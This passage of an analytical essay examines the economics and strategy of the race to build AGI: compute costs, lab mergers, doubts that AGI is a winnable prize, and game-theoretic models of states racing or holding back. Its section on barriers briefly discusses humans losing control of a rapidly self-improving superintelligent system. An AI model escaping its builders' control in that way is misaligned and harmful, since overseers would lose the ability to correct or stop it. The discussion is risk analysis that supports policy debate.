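Future commitments are much larger. Drawing on Anthropic's October prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion and expects it to need more. Spread evenly over ten years, that would be $80 billion a year, about a fifth more than its annualized third-quarter revenue. Amazon alone is to supply up to five gigawatts of new capacity, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. That is roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. The investment firm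 InterCapital values the Amazon contract at more than $100 billion over ten years. By comparison, the latest Chinese state fund for the whole semiconductor industry that Korinek and Vipra mention was worth $47.5 billion.

The same prospectus contains the strongest evidence against the view that cost will keep the field small. Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion, according to Mowshowitz, and in the first half of 2026 it took in $3.9 billion more cash than it paid out. It therefore became one of the world's leading developers using only about $10 billion of its investors' money, presumably because customers paid for much of the rest. If a newcomer could do the same, the formula would allow for more than thirty contenders.

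But Anthropic won its customers when building a leading model cost less. A company starting now has to raise the money for a competitive model before it can sell one, and it has to compete for chips and researchers with leaders that have already committed hundreds of billions of dollars. It also has to convince suppliers that it will be able to pay for years of computing power. The difficulty of convincing them probably keeps out more companies than the money a successful developer eventually loses.

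Smaller differences in cost matter too. Most developers pay a chipmaker's profit margin, and in early 2024 analysts at Wells Fargo estimated that Nvidia had 98 percent of the market for graphics processors in data centers. Google designs its own AI chips, so it avoids some of that margin. Such a saving might decide who competes in a lottery with five equal contenders, which a newcomer can join only if it is at most 25 percent less efficient than they are.

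Even the leading companies have had to choose where to compete. 财联社 reports that OpenAI shelved several expensive side projects, including its video generator Sora, after Sam Altman told staff in 2025 to concentrate on the company's chatbot.

### Who has left or merged

Several well-funded start-ups gave up their independence in 2024. In March Microsoft hired the founders of Inflection AI and most of its staff, and paid the company $650 million for a licence to its technology. Antitrust authorities took an interest in the deal as a possible disguised takeover. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.AI. Korinek and Vipra call these deals "acquisitions-by-proxy", since the buyer got the people without formally buying the company. They think an important reason for the deals seems to have been the start-ups' realisation that the market could support fewer and fewer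 developers.

Other labs have merged or joined larger businesses. Google combined its two AI labs, Google Brain and DeepMind. Despite its fast start, xAI became part of SpaceX less than three years after its founding.

These cases fit the cost argument but don't prove it. Inflection, Adept and Character.AI were never among the leaders, and founders may sell because a buyer offers a good price. A company's departure also doesn't always reduce competition. The people from Inflection joined Microsoft, which could give them far more computing power. Microsoft had relied on OpenAI's models, but by late 2024 it was developing competing models of its own. There may therefore have been more serious attempts to build AGI after Inflection's departure, even with one fewer company.

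The remaining labs are also only partly independent. Microsoft and Nvidia own stakes in OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon in Anthropic, and Alibaba and Tencent in Moonshot AI. Alphabet and Amazon also develop their own models, so they profit from Anthropic's success even when it comes at the expense of those models. There are therefore fewer separate groups with their own money and computing power than there are labs.

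### Why investors still fund new laboratories

The obvious objection is that investors keep risking their own money on new labs. If only a few companies could compete, a start-up with a few dozen staff should not be able to raise $1 billion.

One answer is that investors can profit even if the start-up never reaches the front. Suppose a start-up raises $1 billion at a valuation of $4 billion. If it has a 40 percent chance of selling its team and technology for $12 billion, and will otherwise be worth nothing, it is worth $4.8 billion on average, even if everyone knows it will never build AGI. The Inflection deal was a small example. Being absorbed works like the intermediate prize in Naudé and Dimitri's model, except that the start-up gets it by leaving the race.

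The history of online platforms offers another answer. Many companies entered while the market was young, each hoping to be the survivor, and most of them failed. Heavy investment in new labs now is therefore compatible with a small field later. But unless someone sets a date by which the field should have narrowed, believers in a small field can treat both a wave of new entrants and a wave of failures as evidence for their view.

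Some investors may be betting that the cost argument is wrong. A new lab that finds a much cheaper way to train models wouldn't need $100 billion, and its backers could make a lot of money because the leaders had spent so much on the old method. Sutton's theory doesn't rule this out, since it assumes that spending buys quality at a roughly known rate.

### What would show the cost argument wrong

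The clearest refutation of this argument would be a growing number of independent developers at the frontier even as the cost of staying there rose. If five companies were within four months of the best model in 2026 and twelve were in 2029, with each spending several times as much as before, the prize would be attracting developers faster than rising costs drove them out. The evidence would be weaker if some of those companies depended on a rival for money or chips.

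A newcomer that took the lead after spending $2 billion in total would be even stronger evidence, as long as it hadn't stolen a model or copied one by training on its answers. Matching last year's best model at a low price wouldn't count, because an old model becomes cheaper to match even when building the best model becomes more expensive.

The argument would also fail if extra spending no longer produced noticeably better models. AI would then resemble salt more than soft drinks, and a larger market would support more developers. Prices would fall towards the cost of running the models, and companies with the most expensive data centers might be among the first to leave the market.

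Governments could prove the argument wrong even if competing remains just as expensive. The entry formula applies to contenders who need to break even, and a government that regards AGI as a matter of survival may not care about breaking even. Saudi Arabia or France would still need chips and researchers, and might have to get them from countries that don't want another rival. If several such governments built models close to the best, the number of contenders would depend more on fear and access to chips than on expected profit.

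## The case that there is no final prize

The argument about cost rests on the assumption that AGI is a prize. Some people doubt that it is one, or at least that its first builder could keep it. Some of these doubters expect nothing special to happen when AGI arrives, while others expect it to be worth a great deal, mostly to people who didn't build it.

### A milestone that nobody would notice

In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The bomb was a sensible goal for the Manhattan Project because its explosion clearly showed that it worked, and because it helped end a war and then reshaped world politics. They see no comparable level of ability at which AI changes everything, because AI can be superhuman at one task and fail at an easier one, and they think even a very capable system would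 have little immediate effect.

Their main reason is the time it takes to put an invention to use. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk on the pair's longer paper of the same name, Narayanan separates invention, innovation and diffusion. A large language model is an invention, and a code editor that uses it is an innovation. Diffusion follows as people adopt the product and change how they work. A hospital that wants AI to read its scans needs software that fits its records, which a better model might write, but it also needs a rule about who pays for mistakes, which the model can't settle.

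Kapoor and Narayanan point out that electricity, computers and the internet each took decades to spread. Even during the Industrial Revolution, annual growth averaged less than 3 percent, and it was remarkable because it lasted so long. They also expect the slowest part of the economy to hold back the rest. Suppose a new drug takes ten years to reach patients, six of them in clinical trials. An AI that did everything else instantly would cut the wait to six years, which is less than a twofold speed-up.

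For the same reason, they reject OpenAI's definition of AGI as a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. They think this describes the state of the world more than the AI. A system can't outperform medical researchers unless people let it run large experiments on patients, so a change in the rules could turn the same model into AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) add in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. They cite the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who in 2021 predicted the next five years of technology with remarkable accuracy but later conceded that he was mostly wrong about its effects on society.

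If the rewards take decades to arrive, being first is worth little. Kapoor and Narayanan describe a lead in AI as "a matter of months in a game of decades".

A critic replies in *AI is not normal technology* that AI's effects can be gradual at first even if AI is unlike earlier technologies. How quickly a system develops depends a lot on where it has to learn. According to Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, Google's sister company Waymo took about twenty years to develop self-driving cars because each stage needed painstaking trials on real roads, whereas the chess program AlphaZero surpassed every human player after three hours of games against itself. Narayanan's argument fits the cars. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra explains his view that developers must wait for data from real use, and that people may not want to be test subjects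 in the meantime.

By late 2026, software and mathematics looked more like chess. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), lists recent work in which AI moved a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system and drafted patches for them, and produced hundreds of mathematical papers in a single batch. A computer can check much of this work, so the AI gets feedback quickly and no customer has to reorganise anything first.

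Adoption is harder to judge. According to Graylin, Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $1 billion a year at the start of 2025. Cloutier and colleagues put the rate at over $65 billion by August 2026. Technologies that take decades to spread don't usually start with such fast growth. But $65 billion is only about 0.2 percent of what the world pays its white-collar workers. People who expect slow effects can point to that small share, though another rise of the same proportion would bring it to 14 percent. The disagreement is over whether the growth will continue once the easy customers, such as programmers, have signed up.

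If general AI's effects come slowly, that could either raise or lower the number of contenders. Without a finish line, a company that arrives a year late has lost little, so more companies can stay in the race. But slow rewards are also worth less today. For investors who want a 10 percent annual return, delaying a $10 trillion prize from ten years to thirty cuts its present value from $3.9 trillion to about $570 billion. With an entry cost of $100 billion, the square-root formula then gives two contenders instead of six. The delay would therefore discourage entry, unless sales in the meantime made up for it.

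### Using AI well instead of inventing it first

Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about states relies on the work of the political scientist Jeffrey Ding. In their summary, a country gains from a general-purpose technology mainly by using it productively, and much less by inventing it.

Suppose one country gets a useful AI a year before another, but the share of its offices using the AI rises by 3 percentage points a year, compared with 6 in the other country. The second country catches up two years after the first began. After ten years, 54 percent of the second country's offices use the AI, compared with 30 percent of the first's.

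Kapoor and Narayanan applied this to the United States and China in 2025. They estimated that Chinese developers were at most 6 to 12 months behind, and did not expect secrecy to preserve the gap, since hundreds of thousands of specialists know how to build such models and most work for private companies. They thought America's real advantage was in digitisation, cloud computing and the training of workers. China has since tried to catch up in these areas. Graylin reports that China's "AI Plus" plan aims for 70 percent adoption of new AI devices and agents in six sectors by 2027, and 90 percent by 2030. These are targets for adoption, and an office can meet them without becoming much more productive.

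Graylin's most telling example is that American forces reportedly planned recent operations against Iran with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model that was already 20 months old. They used an old model because the Defense Department takes more than a year to certify one for classified work, which is too slow to make use of a three-month lead. The department could presumably certify models faster in an emergency, though, so the delay makes a lead less valuable only while nobody thinks the lead is decisive.

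Adoption matters less for some uses of AI. Kapoor and Narayanan leave military AI out of their essay. Aschenbrenner's case that a lead of months could be decisive rests largely on hacking, which a small team can do without retraining a workforce. Ding's argument is strong on national wealth but weaker on the fear that brings states into the race.

A government that accepts the argument has little reason to build AGI itself. It can rent a foreign model or download an open-weight one, and spend the money it saves on schools and software. Fewer states would then compete to build AGI. The main exception is a government that expects its suppliers to cut it off. It would want its own model, but one a year behind the best might be enough.

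### Who keeps the profits

Graylin, a technology executive who now studies the economics of AI, accepts that AI will transform the economy but expects its makers to gain little. His example is Cisco, which made equipment for the internet. In March 2000 investors valued Cisco at about $555 billion, more than any other company. They were right about the internet, and Cisco's sales kept growing after the crash, but its shares lost at least 86 percent of their value in two years and did not regain their peak until December 2025.

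He expects the value of AI to pass first to the companies that use it and then, as they compete, to their customers. If AI lets bakeries make ten times as much bread, a $4 loaf falls towards 40 cents, and neither the baker nor the AI company keeps the difference. With colleagues at Stanford, he studied 51 successful uses of AI in organisations that employ more than a million people. The median productivity gain was 71 percent where AI agents worked alone and passed difficult cases to staff, and 30 percent where people had to approve the agents' work. The researchers concluded that in every case the organisation, not the AI model, made the difference.

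This is good evidence that a model alone isn't enough. It is weaker evidence of who gets the money, because a customer whose productivity rises by 71 percent might pay the AI company a lot or almost nothing.

Prices are more direct evidence. In Graylin's comparison, DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $0.87 per million output tokens (the word fragments by which developers charge for text), while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cost $30 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 cost $25. On May 31, 2026, six of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that offers programmers many models, were Chinese and open-source. Graylin compares the most advanced models to supercars in a world that runs on buses and mopeds. Martindale (2026), in *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*, likewise found in September that cheap, adequate models were spreading fast and that cost still strongly influenced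 which models people used.

Genewein and colleagues expect much the same for today's abilities, even though they work for a company that sells such models. They estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today will cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. They think the work will become a commodity with interchangeable suppliers, except for tasks that need the best model available, such as defending a network against attackers who also have good AI.

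Graylin's case is therefore weakest on how much customers will pay for the best model. He wrote in June, when Anthropic's sales were running at $44 billion a year, and he attributed much of that to novelty and the lack of a close substitute. By the third quarter they were running at $67 billion a year, at prices far above DeepSeek's. A few months of growth don't refute him, since Cisco also grew quickly before its shares fell. But Cisco's history supports a narrower conclusion than his, because the company remained large and profitable while investors who had paid too much for its shares lost money.

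Competition for profits should reduce the number of developers. Under the formula for entry, the number of contenders halves from ten to five if developers can keep only a quarter of a $10 trillion prize. Those that remain may be companies that don't need to profit from models. Graylin argues that Alibaba gives its models away partly because they bring in customers for its cloud services. Such a developer can stay in a market where nobody makes money from models, which keeps down the prices its rivals can charge.

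### AGI as the work of many companies

The arguments about profit still assume that one company builds AGI and then tries to sell it. Hamish Low and a co-author question this in *AGI will result from an ecosystem not a single firm* (2025). They criticize *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and others in which, as they read it, the leading lab has practically unlimited capital and fast-growing revenue. They think the need for investors, suppliers and paying customers would slow such a lab down. If it struggled to make money, it couldn't keep increasing the computing power it uses for its own research. They also expect much of the work to take place in other companies, so no single lab would hold all the economic power.

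The argument about dependence has held up well, as even Anthropic relies on Amazon and SpaceX for computing power. The argument about money has held up less well, at least for the leading companies, since Anthropic has used only a small part of what its investors gave it and OpenAI has been able to spend far more than it earns. If a lack of money is slowing AI companies, it is slowing others more than these two.

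A company that needs suppliers also doesn't have to share its profits equally with them. A phone maker can depend on hundreds of suppliers and still take most of the profit, if each supplier is easy to replace and the phone maker is not.

*Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026) uses the word "ecosystem" in a different sense. It suggests that AGI may arrive as a society of AI agents whose joint abilities exceed those of any one model. One company could own every agent in such a society, so this idea doesn't imply that many companies would share the prize.

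If Low and his co-author are right, the number of labs is a poor measure of how many companies are taking part. Three labs might train the leading models while hundreds of companies supply chips, electricity, data and products and share in the gains. A company that can earn a share without training a model has less reason to try to build one.

### What talk of AGI is good for

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argued in 2025 that the promise of AGI is useful to the companies that say they are pursuing it, whether or not it comes true. It persuades investors to keep paying for data centers. It also makes other concerns look small, which is why the institute's researchers call AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". They cite Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who dismissed worries about AI's effect on the climate by saying that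 AGI has the best chance of solving climate change. The claim that someone else will build AGI anyway also gives governments an excuse not to regulate the AI that already exists.

The institute also cites the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which the Reagan administration spent $1 billion in the 1980s. Hope for new military abilities and fear of Japan drove the program, which failed to meet its own goals.

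A company's motive for making a claim doesn't show that the claim is false. Companies also spend the money they raise from the promise on chips and researchers, which may help them deliver some of what they promised. The institute's technical evidence is mixed. It cited a survey in which 76 percent of AI researchers thought scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI, and they may still be right. But it also endorsed scholars who held that large models can only remix what people have already made. Genewein and colleagues credit AI with finding faster ways to multiply matrices, which are hard to describe as a remix.

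Talk of AGI probably increases the number of contenders as long as investors believe it. If investors stopped believing it, start-ups without sales would drop out first, leaving companies that already have data centers and customers. The institute expects those few companies to end up with the power in any case.

### AGI arrives, twice

In September 2026 two technology executives said that AGI had arrived. OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on September 3, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. In a separate interview he said, "I do think we're there." Five days later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that "AGI has arrived". Huang had reason to be pleased, because OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and had 400,000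 more on the way, according to Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. He had also declared AGI before, according to the headline of TechRadar's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang once again declares 'AGI has arrived'*.

Neither man gave a definition or a test. In *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), the AGI Society, which runs a research conference on the subject, therefore compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over the years. It found no generally accepted test for AGI. Astra did very well on some measures, including ARC-AGI-3, which puts a system into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. Astra scored 62.7 percent under the testers' standard conditions and 99.9 percent when it could keep its reasoning from one request to the next. It needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of the levels. The benchmark's designers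 warn that even a perfect score wouldn't prove that a system is AGI.

Astra's other results varied more. It scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, but 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 57.9 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line tasks. Nobody had tested it on several other abilities that researchers have proposed as parts of general intelligence. For Turing's imitation game, in which a machine must pass for a person in conversation, the society had evidence only from earlier GPT models. The society also warned against crediting Astra with the work of other systems. A stronger, unreleased OpenAI model had produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and Astra had only formalised and checked it.

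The declarations changed very little. In mid-September the heads of Google DeepMind still wrote "As we near AGI" on the website of their DeepMind Institute. By December an Anthropic model had the top score on the index that Raschka used, so if Astra had reached AGI, its lead lasted about three months at most. The claim had no regulatory effect either. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, notes that the American review Brockman mentioned is voluntary and that Europe has no check before release.

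From 2019, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft allowed OpenAI's board to withdraw Microsoft's rights to its technology after declaring that it had reached AGI. On April 27, 2026, the companies replaced that clause with a fixed date in 2032, according to *Why there is no AGI*. Asked in September whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

Kapoor and Narayanan predicted all this for a company's announcement of AGI, but it is weaker evidence for their view of AI itself. Someone who believes in a final prize can say that nothing happened because Astra isn't AGI, and since AGI has no agreed definition, nobody can show that they are wrong.

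### The prize after AGI

Believers in a final prize can also say that the prize is superintelligence, not AGI. Good's "last invention" was a machine far more intelligent than the cleverest person. If that is right, it is no surprise that September was quiet, and companies that have just built something they call AGI are right to keep racing.

*What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), an essay published by Google DeepMind in November, summarises four routes from AGI to superintelligence that Genewein and his colleagues had described at length in an earlier report. Developers could scale up models and data, which favours those with the most money. They could find a fundamentally different method, which gives newcomers a chance. They could get large numbers of AI agents to work together, which would favour whoever could run the most agents or organise them best. Or AI could improve AI, through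 recursive self-improvement. The routes can combine, so a contender that is weak on one might still compete on another.

DeepMind's researchers would call a system superintelligent only if it outdid tens of thousands of experts working together for ten years, in almost every field, according to Wallstreetcn's *谷歌DeepMind重磅报告*. But they see intelligence as a continuum, and suggest that society may go through a series of large changes instead of a single one. The economist Tyler Cowen took a similar view when he spoke at DeepMind in July. He accepted that very powerful AI was coming, but called it "a continuum rather than a discrete point" (Cowen 2026, *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*). On this view, making superintelligence the final prize instead of general AI only postpones the question of how anyone would know who had won it.

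Recursive self-improvement is a stronger reply, because it doesn't depend on there being a finish line. If better AI speeds up research, growth can accelerate. Suppose AI's ability doubles in 12 months, then again in 6, then in 3, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before. An unlimited number of doublings would fit into two years. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth. While it lasted, a small head start would become an enormous gap in ability.

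AI progress can't keep accelerating forever, and Genewein and colleagues expect obstacles to slow it long before it becomes infinitely fast. Experiments, especially physical ones, take time even when an AI runs them. One of the group, Alexander Lerchner, suspects that today's AI is good at recombining human concepts but can't discover fundamentally new ones. He thinks a model trained only on science from before Newton would struggle to arrive at general relativity. Nobody knows when such obstacles would begin to matter, because AI has only just started to automate AI research.

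Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that AI will reach runaway self-improvement, but admit that they could be wrong and want early warning systems for it. They also argue that even much better AI would spread through the economy only as fast as people could adopt it. Slow adoption would prevent a sudden fortune, because a lab with superintelligence would still need customers, but it wouldn't prevent a decisive lead. A lab that uses AI to improve its AI doesn't have to wait for hospitals or law firms to adopt anything, and neither does a state that uses it to break into a rival's computers.

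The number of contenders after AGI would then depend on how soon self-improvement slowed down. An early slowdown would let followers catch up, and the market for superintelligence would be as crowded as today's market for AI models. If self-improvement continued for longer, only developers already close to the front when it began would have much of a chance, and a company two years behind would do better to sell them chips than to compete with them.

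## The case that nobody can win the race

Other critics of the race accept that superintelligence could let its owner dominate every rival, and think this is why nobody could safely win. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes this argument about states. It responds to people who wanted the United States to race, including a congressional advisory commission that had just recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI.

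The case for racing depends on two assumptions. One is that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and the other is that governments understand this and care most about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman grant both assumptions without defending them, and argue that anyone who holds both should be afraid to race.

### Three barriers between a state and the prize

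The first barrier is war. Nuclear powers deter each other because each could still retaliate after an attack. If superintelligence could disable a state's nuclear weapons, that state would have a strong reason to stop a rival's project before it was finished. It might use cyberattacks, conventional strikes on data centers or even small nuclear weapons, and hope that the war stayed limited.

The leader could escape this danger if its rivals didn't realise what superintelligence could do, but then it would have no reason to race them. It could try to keep the project secret, but enormous data centers and their power supply are hard to hide. Its rivals might also hold off attacking because they expected to win, but in a race that close nobody would have time to spare for safety. If rivals can steal the leader's model through espionage, its lead disappears, and if they can't, they have more reason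 to attack.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) also oppose racing but are less sure that a rival would attack. Governments may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late. Cyberattacks might not work, and it is hard to imagine a government bombing a nuclear power's data centers to stop research that looks harmless. They think an attack would become much more likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

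They worry more about misjudgement. Governments can't count AI ability the way they count missiles, so two states could each enter a war expecting to win. A state that feared AI could disable its nuclear weapons might also fire them early in a crisis, even if no AI could do so. Rivals can also stop each other without going to war. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models a contest between the United States and China in which both end up sabotaging each other, although both economies would grow faster if they cooperated.

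Loss of control is the second barrier. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely it is in general, but argue that a decisive advantage makes it more likely. To defeat every army and every other AI, a system would probably have to improve so quickly that nobody else could keep up. Its builders would have little time to develop ways of controlling it, and methods that worked on weaker systems might fail. Losing control would also do more harm, because the system would be stronger than any army.

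The third barrier is concentration of power. Whoever controlled such a system, whether a company, a project leader or a few officials, could overpower opponents at home as well as abroad. Winning the race might therefore end the democracy that the United States had entered it to defend. This is probably the weakest deterrent of the three, because the people who decide whether to race may be the ones who would gain that power, and because losing democracy is not a risk for a dictatorship.

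A state has to get past all three barriers, so even a moderate risk at each one leaves it with poor odds. If it had a 70 percent chance of passing each barrier, it would have about a 34 percent chance of passing all three.

Rendall and colleagues warn that a state that starts a race can lose it, a simpler danger than the other two they name, war and loss of control. They also question Aschenbrenner's hope that the United States could build a lead and then use part of it to work on safety. To do that, the country would have to reach superintelligence without provoking an attack, and its government would have to want to slow down once it was ahead. They see little sign that the current administration would want to.

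### Two games

Even if racing is so dangerous, states might be unable to avoid it if they are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence instead presents a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a rabbit alone. Each prefers to hunt the stag if the other will, and the rabbit if the other won't.

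If a rival holds back, a player's best reply is to race in a prisoner's dilemma but to hold back too in a trust dilemma.

The same contest can be either game, depending on the chance of catastrophe. The table below uses a simple model from *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. Suppose winning is worth 10, losing is worth −10, a catastrophe is worth −90 to each side, and both sides get 0 if nobody builds superintelligence. A side that races alone gets there first. If both race, each has an even chance of getting there first, and the risk of catastrophe is the same as when only one does. The table shows your average result when that risk is 5 percent and when it is 20 percent.

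| Your choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 at either risk | −14 at 5% risk, −26 at 20% |
| Race | 5 at 5% risk, −10 at 20% | −4.5 at 5% risk, −18 at 20% |

At 5 percent, racing is better in both columns, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. Both sides race and end up with −4.5, although they could have had 0. At 20 percent, racing is still the best reply to a rival that races, but the best reply to restraint is restraint. The change comes at 10 percent, where a lone racer's 90 percent chance of gaining 10 exactly balances its 10 percent chance of losing 90. In general, if winning is worth *W* and a catastrophe costs *D*, the turning point is

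*W*/(*W* + *D*).

The harm from losing to the rival doesn't appear in this formula, because a state can't lose to a rival that is holding back. Aschenbrenner's fear of a permanent dictatorship therefore can't turn a trust dilemma back into a prisoner's dilemma, but it does make trust harder. At a 20 percent risk, a state should hold back if it is at least 44 percent sure that its rival will. If the harm from losing is 100 instead of 10, the state needs to be 81 percent sure.

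Katzke and Futerman expect that even imperfect monitoring could give states enough confidence to hold back, because a race would be so much worse than mutual restraint. But in one of their own examples, the United States is about to build superintelligence and goes ahead despite the danger to humanity. It sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of the system if it continues and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it stops. It considers these outcomes equally bad, so stopping would be worthwhile only if it were more than 90 percent sure that China would hold back.

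### What each model assumes

The best-known formal version of the prisoner's dilemma comes from the research organisation RAND. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, let two countries choose between a normal pace and a faster, riskier one. Exactly one of them gets AGI. It receives *A*, and the other receives a smaller benefit, *B*, from using what the first has built. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance falls to *x*. Both pay a cost *c* if either accelerates. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

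(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 30 percent. Accelerating against a careful rival raises a country's chance of being first from 50 to 70 percent, which is worth 16. If the shared cost is less than 16, both countries accelerate. If it is more, careful development by both becomes stable, as long as each expects it of the other. The model therefore allows for both games, despite the report's title.

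The model assumes that exactly one country gets AGI. This rules out the possibility that nobody builds it, so restraint in the model can only mean building it more slowly. It also rules out the possibility that both countries build it. If the slower one could build its own a few months later, *B* might be 90, and accelerating would be worth only 2. A much smaller danger would then be enough to make restraint stable. The prisoner's dilemma is therefore most convincing to people who already think being second is nearly worthless.

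In a longer version, the countries choose a pace and keep to it for many rounds, earning money from ordinary AI until AGI arrives. Suppose accelerating is worth 10 more than the shared cost. If there is a 10 percent chance of AGI in each round, careful development is stable as long as it earns at least 1.1 more per round than racing alone. If the chance is 50 percent, it must earn 10 more. Restraint becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer. It may already be hard, since the companies with the best models seem to earn more than slower ones.

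Unlike RAND's model, the one in the LessWrong post lets both sides choose not to build anything. Its author, who teaches philosophy, was answering the claim that an agreement makes no sense unless the chance of catastrophe is well above 50 percent. By the formula for the turning point, that is true only if a catastrophe is no worse than victory is good. If a catastrophe is 99 times as bad as victory is good, a 1 percent risk is enough to justify an agreement. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the chance at 10 percent or more, according to the post.

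The model's weak point is its assumption about how much victory is worth. One reader replied that a leader might value winning very highly because he expects superintelligence to save him from ageing and death. The turning point could then be 50 percent after all. The model also assumes that the world would be no worse than today's if nobody built superintelligence. Anyone who thinks millions of people would die because cures came later will disagree.

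*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) adds a leader and a laggard. Each state either races, with a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses, which means putting safety first and moving more slowly. A state that pauses can still win, with no risk of catastrophe. A safe win is worth 1, and *C* is the harm from a catastrophe on the same scale. So in this model, too, states give up less by pausing than they would under a permanent ban, because even if both pause, one of them eventually gets a perfectly safe superintelligence.

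In one setting, the winner takes everything and even small differences in ability matter. If two states are equally able, the formulas imply that each does best to race when the other pauses, as long as *C* is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9 the states face a trust dilemma, and above 8.9 each would pause even if the other raced. If the loser of a safe race keeps 30 percent of the value, the first threshold falls to 0.8, so a smaller prize for winning makes a moratorium easier.

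An unequal race can have a worse outcome, called "subversion", in which only the state that is behind, and in more of a hurry, keeps racing. Suppose the leader has an 88 percent chance of winning when both states make the same choice, and *C* is 2. The leader is better off pausing, because it would probably win anyway and most of the danger comes from its own haste. The laggard is better off racing, because that raises its chance of winning from 12 percent to 38 percent.

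Roussel and colleagues think a stable moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly recognise the danger. They cite warnings from experts, opinion polls and the government safety institutes founded since 2023. This evidence shows growing concern among researchers and the public, but the model depends on concern among the people who decide. Rendall and colleagues quote one of those people, President Trump, as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

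So the models have more in common than their titles suggest. In each of them, once the danger is large enough compared with the advantage of being first, it makes sense for a competitor to show restraint if the others do. The models differ in what counts as restraint and in how much being first is worth, and game theory cannot determine the value of being first.

### Racing at an expected loss

The economist David Tan argues that the size of the danger may not matter at all once a race has begun. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, compares the country that deploys AGI first with the one that follows. Let *V* be the value of a safe AGI, π the chance that it is safe, *D* the cost of a catastrophe to each country and *I* the cost of deployment. If the winner takes everything, the leader expects

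π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*,

and the follower expects

−(1 − π)*D*.

The catastrophe harms the leader and the follower equally, so its size, *D*, doesn't affect whether a country is better off leading or following. Leading is better whenever π*V* is greater than *I*.

For example, suppose that a safe AGI is worth $10 trillion, deployment costs $1 trillion, a catastrophe would cost each country $100 trillion and the chance of safety is 80 percent. The leader expects to lose $13 trillion and the follower $20 trillion, so each country would still rather lead. A country will deploy to get ahead of its rival once a safe AGI is worth $1.25 trillion, but deployment breaks even only at $26.25 trillion. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". If a catastrophe would cost twice as much, the upper limit rises to $51.25 trillion and the lower limit stays the same.

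A country that trusts itself more than its rival has even more reason to go first. If it thinks the rival's AGI has only a 70 percent chance of being safe, it expects to lose $30 trillion by following. Tan calls the extra $10 trillion the "saviour premium". It grows with the cost of a catastrophe, so the people who fear AGI most may be the keenest to build it before anyone else.

Tan's result depends on comparing only leading and following. In the example, a country whose rival was also willing to wait could choose between losing $13 trillion and losing nothing, so the danger would again affect its choice. Tan deliberately leaves out this possibility because he thinks the race is already under way and each side should expect the other to speed up. His model therefore describes the right-hand column of the table, where the rival races, which means it explains why a race is hard to stop but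 can't show that states were bound to start one.

Sharing the prize would also weaken the pressure. If the follower received half of it, nobody would gain by going first. In the example, the follower would need about 49 percent for the countries to be as cautious as someone looking after both of them would be. A country that expects to dominate its rival is unlikely to agree to that share, and even less likely to honor the agreement afterwards.

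Companies can end up in much the same position. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that in a large enough market, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off on average.

### Who would still race

If every contender believed that nobody could win, and was confident that the others agreed, few would race for superintelligence. The number of contenders would then depend more on what each believed about the others than on the size of the prize.

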